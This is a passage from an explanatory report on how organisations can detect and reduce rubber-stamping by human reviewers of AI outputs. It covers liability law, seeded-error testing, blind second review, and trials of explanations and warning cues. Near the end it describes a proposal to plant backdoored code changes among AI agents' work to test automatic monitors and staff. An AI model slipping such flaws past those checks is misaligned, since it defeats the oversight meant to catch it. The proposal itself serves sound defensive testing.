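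In England, however, people must generally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, which may be before they discover that software was involved. A claimant who wins receives compensation only if they also show, for example, negligence or a breach of their human rights. A person could therefore get a benefit restored but receive nothing for the home they lost while waiting.

Governments sometimes pay when the harm is large enough. In 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to victims of Robodebt, but the money comes from taxpayers, not from the people who ran the scheme.

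Ministers answer to parliament for their departments, even if they knew nothing about an individual case. This accountability can lead to changes that a junior official could not make, but its results are unpredictable. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal two months before an election, and the same prime minister led the next government.

### What changes for software makers

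The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will make it easier for injured people to sue developers. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that enter the market or first come into use after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the Directive, software is a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it online, and AI developers are treated as manufacturers. The Directive also makes it harder for them to avoid liability by blaming the reviewer. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a developer cannot rely only on an instruction that a doctor must check every result. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. This arguably covers automation bias, though courts have yet to decide. A third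 party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

Claimants will find it easier to get evidence. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can still try to disprove these presumptions.

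A wrong output is not necessarily a defect, however. A product is defective only if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and no scan-reading software finds every tumour. The manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm, which makes it much more useful in medicine than in the other sectors.

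| Harm caused by defective software | Can the person claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured after a missed diagnosis | Yes |
| An applicant loses money because a lender refuses a loan | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A company loses sales because security software isolates its server | No, because only individuals can claim |
| A claimant wrongly loses a benefit | Not for the lost money, but possibly for a resulting psychological illness |

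Discrimination does not trigger liability by itself either, so a woman refused credit because of a biased model must rely on equality or data protection law. The European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims.

National parliaments have to turn the Directive into national law before patients can use it against private companies. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of EU countries had published draft laws. Software already on the market stays under the old rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

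### What a contract can shift

Software suppliers can use contracts to limit their liability to a hospital or bank. For example, a hospital might pay €200,000 a year for diagnostic software under a contract that requires a doctor to check every output and caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If a patient wins €3 million from the hospital for negligence, the hospital can recover at most €200,000 from the supplier under the contract, even if the software made the original mistake.

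Under the new Directive, the patient could instead sue the supplier for the full amount. Reed Smith, a law firm, explains that companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. But the hospital and the supplier may still agree how to divide the cost. A supplier with enough bargaining power might make the hospital agree to reimburse it if a doctor failed to check the output properly.

The contract can therefore move the loss back to the hospital after the patient has been paid. Before signing, a hospital should ask how often doctors catch this software's errors. If they catch only a third, the hospital would be agreeing to a standard of review that its doctors cannot meet.

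### Does liability make reviewers careful or defensive?

Accountability can reduce automation bias. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors on a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. When the Chinese lender described earlier began to count defaults against its loan officers, they used private information better but handled complicated applications worse.

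Neither study tested the threat of a lawsuit. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients treated in military hospitals could not sue for negligence. Their findings suggest that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent without measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued may therefore have been providing some care mainly to protect themselves. The study did not involve AI, but an unnecessary biopsy after a false alarm would be the same kind of self-protection.

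The mock-jury results suggest that doctors worried about being sued might be reluctant to override an AI warning, and so would catch fewer of its false alarms. They might also read each scan twice, which could reveal real errors or merely produce a better record for court. Showing jurors the AI's error rate could weaken doctors' incentive to agree with it, because jurors would know that a careful doctor sometimes has to disagree.

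Fear of blame can lead banks to report too many innocent customers and benefits officers to approve too much.

There is less evidence on whether liability makes managers more careful. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's bank regulators, about 95 per cent of firms surveyed said the senior managers regime had improved individual behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so this is weak evidence. Putting pressure on managers is still more promising than putting it on reviewers, because managers can hire more reviewers or withdraw a bad system. An analyst with 400 files to approve by the end of the day can respond to the threat of liability only by refusing to sign, and the bank can find someone else to sign.

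## How can rubber-stamping be detected and reduced?

A bank may not know that its analysts sign whatever the software recommends, because every file carries a proper approval. Its managers can easily count overrides, but they may wrongly take a very low override rate by itself as proof of rubber-stamping. Careful reviewers will also rarely change the outputs of an AI that is nearly always right.

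A higher rate is not reassuring either. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 outputs from different systems.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2%) | 500 (5%) |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 400 |
| False-override rate | 3% | 3.1% |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 294 | 295 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |

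The second reviewer lets through four times as many errors as the first. This difference would show up in an audit of the outputs they approved but not in an audit of their overrides, because about a quarter of each reviewer's overrides are right.

The override rate is more useful if the organisation knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. Each correction requires an override, so the share of errors that reviewers catch can be no higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. Polish job-centre advisers reportedly changed about 0.5 per cent of profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, the advisers corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If someone never overrides a system that is known to make errors, Ghanem treats this as a warning sign that they are not reviewing it.

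### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded error is an output that an organisation knows is wrong and places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, with X-ray machines that add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

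In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some screeners may get easier images by chance, so the researchers calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill. Reliability was 0.7 with about 100 planted images per screener, provided that screeners missed more than a tenth of the images on average.

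That is enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual. Under the standard formula, giving each person k times as many tests changes a reliability of r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.8 would therefore take about 170 images, and 0.9 about 390.

The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that scores on planted errors can indicate how well reviewers catch real ones.

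A bank would collect results much more slowly. If an underwriter handles 100 loan applications a month and 3 per cent are seeded, that underwriter would take nearly three years to complete 100 tests. A team of 20 underwriters would complete 100 in under two months, and 100 tests are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The bank could then judge its review process as a whole, but it would have too few results per underwriter to decide which one to retrain.

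Seeded errors need to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Lijo planted several kinds of error in financial drafts, including swapped digits and figures from an old period or another company. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught most swapped digits but fewer than a third of the errors that required accounting knowledge to spot, so a bank that planted only swapped digits would overestimate its reviewers. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method.

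Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of the AI's errors but only 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which means that either the planted errors are too easy or the reviewers have the same blind spots as the AI.

A low catch rate can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A log of the documents reviewers opened can help separate these causes. Lijo's AI reviewer caught a third of planted errors when it could look up one figure per draft and all of them when it could look up nine, so it missed errors only where it had not looked. Human reviewers who open the right document and still miss the error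 probably need training more than they need extra time.

Seeding errors takes up reviewers' time, and it measures the false-override rate only if the organisation also includes cases it knows to be correct. The software must also stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. A hospital could use old scans with a known diagnosis, and a benefits agency could invent claimants. Both are much safer than putting a false statement in a real person's file.

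### Timing reviews and checking approvals

Review times are easier to collect because most software already records when someone opens and closes a file. To interpret them, a manager needs to time a few competent people carefully reviewing typical cases. If that takes six minutes, an analyst who approves most files in 20 seconds is probably not examining them. Managers should look at the fastest reviews as well as the average, since long reviews of difficult files can raise the average and hide hundreds of instant approvals.

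A very short review time can show that a review was nominal, but a longer one doesn't prove that the review was good, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the AI.

A blind second review examines the decisions themselves. The organisation takes a random sample of the outputs that its reviewers approved unchanged, and another person decides each case without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. This distinguishes the two reviewers in the table, because a sample of 500 approvals from each would contain about five errors for the first reviewer and 21 for the second.

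The organisation can then estimate the catch rate. Five errors in 500 approvals suggest about 100 in all 9,606 of the first reviewer's approvals. An audit of overrides would show that the reviewer had corrected another 100, which gives a catch rate of 50 per cent.

Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to 3 per cent of correct outputs, they will raise about 15 false objections in each sample of 500, three times the number of real errors in the first reviewer's sample, so a third person has to settle the disagreements. For work with no single right answer, such as a reply to a patient, the auditor should ask whether the approved version was unsafe, not whether it matches what they would have written.

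### Waiting to see what happened

Later outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. Cancer services count tumours that appear after a clear screening result, and lenders count defaults. But these outcomes may take years to appear, and they do not always show whether the reviewer was at fault. For example, a careful analyst can approve a borrower who then loses their job and defaults.

Some outcomes remain unknown, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the people its analysts want to refuse. In the earlier lending example, a loan with an 18 per cent chance of default loses $1,220 on average, so 50 such loans would cost about $61,000. Fifty loans would give only a rough estimate, and lending to people who may be unable to repay can also harm them.

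Hospitals cannot randomly send home patients who may have cancer, but their ordinary procedures can create the same gap. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes an NHS trust that used AI to assess 1,230 suspicious skin lesions in three months. An independent dermatologist reviewed 519 of the assessments. The other 711 lesions were next seen by a dermatologist in person, which provides a check on the AI. But 274 of the 519 led to a discharge before any in-person appointment, and the trust might learn of a missed cancer among these only if the patient came back.

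### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who must record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output cannot simply approve it. Without this step, they may anchor on the output. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants files on defendants awaiting trial, some of which included an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on the number.

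Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer reduced their over-reliance on AI. Records of these first judgements also let an organisation count how often reviewers switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often the AI's answer leads them to correct a mistake.

However, the AI may prevent fewer errors if reviewers judge each case before seeing its output. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Judging first also takes longer, so a hospital could require it in only a random tenth of cases to measure its doctors' dependence on the AI without slowing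 all their work.

Reviewers who see the AI's answer may treat it as more independent of their own judgment than it is. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, which studies the digital economy, says people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If an analyst and a credit model use the same bank statements, their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. The researcher suggests training AI to focus on information the person is not already using.

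### Explanations can make reviewers more obedient

An explanation might help a reviewer find the flaw in an AI's recommendation, or it might just make the recommendation more convincing. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard Business School experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others also saw its written reasons.

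Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it rejected an idea. Written reasons increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than unexplained recommendations. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a more negative result from a later version of the research, in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. The entries came from a real competition, but it is harder to establish which start-up idea deserved to advance than whether a patient had a tumour.

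Spitzer and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different kind of explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI, and the others saw either GPT-4's answer alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Improvement over radiologists without AI | How often they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
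|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the AI's mistakes. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the answer alone. Much of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still showed a benefit in one statistical check that allowed for this, but another check, limited to cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant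 effect.

The evidence against the ranked list is stronger, although GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. This is a problem for designers, because listing alternatives seems like a natural way to discourage doctors from fixing on one answer.

The reviewer's existing knowledge also seems to matter. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced the public's accuracy by 14.6 per cent, and adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1 per cent. The doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Explanations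 did not make them significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone did, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) argues that people shown an AI's reasoning trust it more and make less use of what only they know. This is a particular risk for credit analysts, who are most useful when they know something the model does not. In the flooded joinery example, a persuasive explanation of the fall in sales could discourage the analyst from ringing the owner to ask about it.

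A clearer display can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed what an AI agent had been asked to do and what it had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Warning lights

Software could instead warn reviewers which outputs to distrust. In Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three AI models of different families.

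Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is one of the more encouraging results for any remedy, and it did not require doctors to judge every case twice. But the trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped, and the reasoning score does not measure how often doctors caught AI errors. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists a single site in Lahore and an entry requirement of at least ten hours of AI training.

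Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes a warning light look more useful than it would be in most clinics. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. Doctors would see 16 justified warnings and 49 false ones, and might start to ignore the warnings. The other four errors would get a reassuring green light. An error is most likely to get a green light when all the models make the same mistake, which is also when the doctor's own judgement matters most.

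### Time, training and the freedom to disagree

Under an EU regulation quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cabin baggage screeners should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. The evidence for the 20-minute limit is thin. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that longer sessions would suit many airports.

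A bank can work out how many files its analysts can properly review without copying the 20 minutes. If a review takes six minutes, an analyst with seven hours can do 70 a day. An analyst given 400 will skim most of them. The bank should then hire more analysts, or let some decisions go through without approval and check a sample, as security teams can do with pre-authorised actions. Marking the unchecked files as unreviewed would keep the bank's records accurate.

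Reviewers with too little time may also dislike the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. Their preferences do not show that these methods catch more errors, but a manager could test that by planting known errors in the AI's output.

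Rewards for catching errors become expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why motivating people to oversee more reliable systems can be harder and more expensive. Suppose that properly checking an output takes a reviewer £1 worth of effort and always reveals any error. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each error found would have to exceed £50 if one output in 50 is wrong, but £500 if one in 500 is. Planting errors in another 3 per cent of outputs would reduce the £500 threshold to about £31. The organisation would also need to penalise false overrides, or reviewers could earn more by objecting to everything.

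The wrong bonus can make reviewers avoid information, so a bank that rewards its analysts only for repayment should not expect them to look for discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

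The earlier trial with 44 AI-trained doctors showed that training has limits. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of them consulted ChatGPT when it was optional. Practice with feedback may work better than a course about AI's weaknesses. Planted errors make immediate feedback possible because the organisation already knows the right answer. Ghanem also recommends regular practice without AI, with planted errors to check whether reviewers can still do the task unaided.

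Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the AI without damaging their careers. Organisations that ask reviewers to justify only their overrides in writing could also ask them to justify a random sample of approvals. A second official who is not the reviewer's line manager could examine disputed overrides, and managers could check whether reviewers who frequently override the AI get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues. The case for these protections rests mainly on examples such as the Polish job centres rather than on experiments.

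### Four conditions and how to test them

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, researchers at Duke and at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital. They argue that involving a clinician is not enough, and that effective human judgement also requires the clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

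Authority and the ability to intervene are easy to confuse. For example, a doctor may be entitled to reject an AI's treatment plan but unable to stop the pharmacy from acting on it because the software has already sent the order. The researchers want hospitals to consider both at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, so that safety does not depend on each clinician's vigilance.

Ghanem's indicators of competent review, designed for security work, provide ways to check most of the four.

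| Condition | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Catch rate on seeded errors, with and without AI | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Time | Review time compared with the time the task needs; length of the queue | Reviewers who spend long enough but defer anyway |
| Authority | Whether managers reverse or punish justified overrides | Reviewers who never try |
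| Ability to intervene | Drills that measure how long it takes to stop an action | Harm that happens before anyone notices a problem |

The last two rows adapt his list, which uses drills to measure the authority to halt and reporting lines to measure independence. He also suggests auditing decision records for missing information. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that hospitals specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and authority, and how they document it.

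The four conditions leave out motivation, which is on the EDPS's list described earlier. Chan's participants could have read the explanations but chose not to. Poor motivation would show only in the results of the review, such as the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

### What the sectors could borrow from one another

Each of the four sectors already has part of what it needs.

| Sector | Checks already in use | Checks it could borrow |
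|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Two readers per mammogram in some countries; cancers found after a clear result | Seeded errors, using old cases with known diagnoses |
| Finance | Records of overrides; repayment of approved loans | Blind second review of refusals and closed money-laundering alerts |
| Cybersecurity | Planted flaws to test software | Planted alerts to test analysts |
| Public administration | Appeals, audits and inquiries | Blind review of a sample before decisions take effect |

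Healthcare's second readings are the most thorough of these checks, but they are too expensive for every routine loan or benefit claim. Banks and agencies could concentrate them where errors seem most likely, much as MASAI used a risk score to allocate readers. They would still need to give some randomly chosen cases a second reading, or they would miss errors in cases the score rated low-risk.

Security teams could adopt seeded errors most easily, because they can stage a harmless attack on their own network and know which alerts should follow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that develop advanced AI. They would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among their AI agents' work and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the staff. The paper reports that nobody has yet run a comparable test of the human reviewers,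 or at least nobody has published one.

Public agencies stand to benefit most from checking decisions early, because appeals often come too late or not at all. A monthly blind review of 200 proposed benefit cuts could have shown Australian officials that income averaging was producing false debts, if the second reviewers had access to payslips.

The evidence for the remedies is weaker than the evidence for the measurements. Airports have tested seeded errors in daily work, and lenders' repayment data come from real loans. But the 2026 trials of explanations and warning cues used written cases instead of real patients, and Chan's lenders and the people who read Green and Chen's pretrial files were also taking part in experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work in the field is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. A hospital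 that introduces traffic-light cues should seed errors for a few months beforehand and continue afterwards, to see whether its doctors catch more of them.
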